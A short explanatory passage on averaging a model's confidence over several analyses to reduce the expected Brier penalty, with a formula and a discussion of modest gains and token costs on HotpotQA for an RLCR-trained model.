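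A developer can also average the confidence from several analyses of one answer. If those confidences have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the average of *K* of them has an expected Brier penalty of

$$(m - y)^2 + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

Averaging can therefore lower the penalty by at most *s*². If the standard deviation *s* is 0.1, the reduction is at most 0.01, which is small compared with the RLCR model's Brier score of 0.21 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues found only a modest improvement, which they attribute to the low variation between analyses. Averaging four analyses achieves three quarters of the possible gain, but on HotpotQA each extra analysis uses more tokens than a whole response without one.
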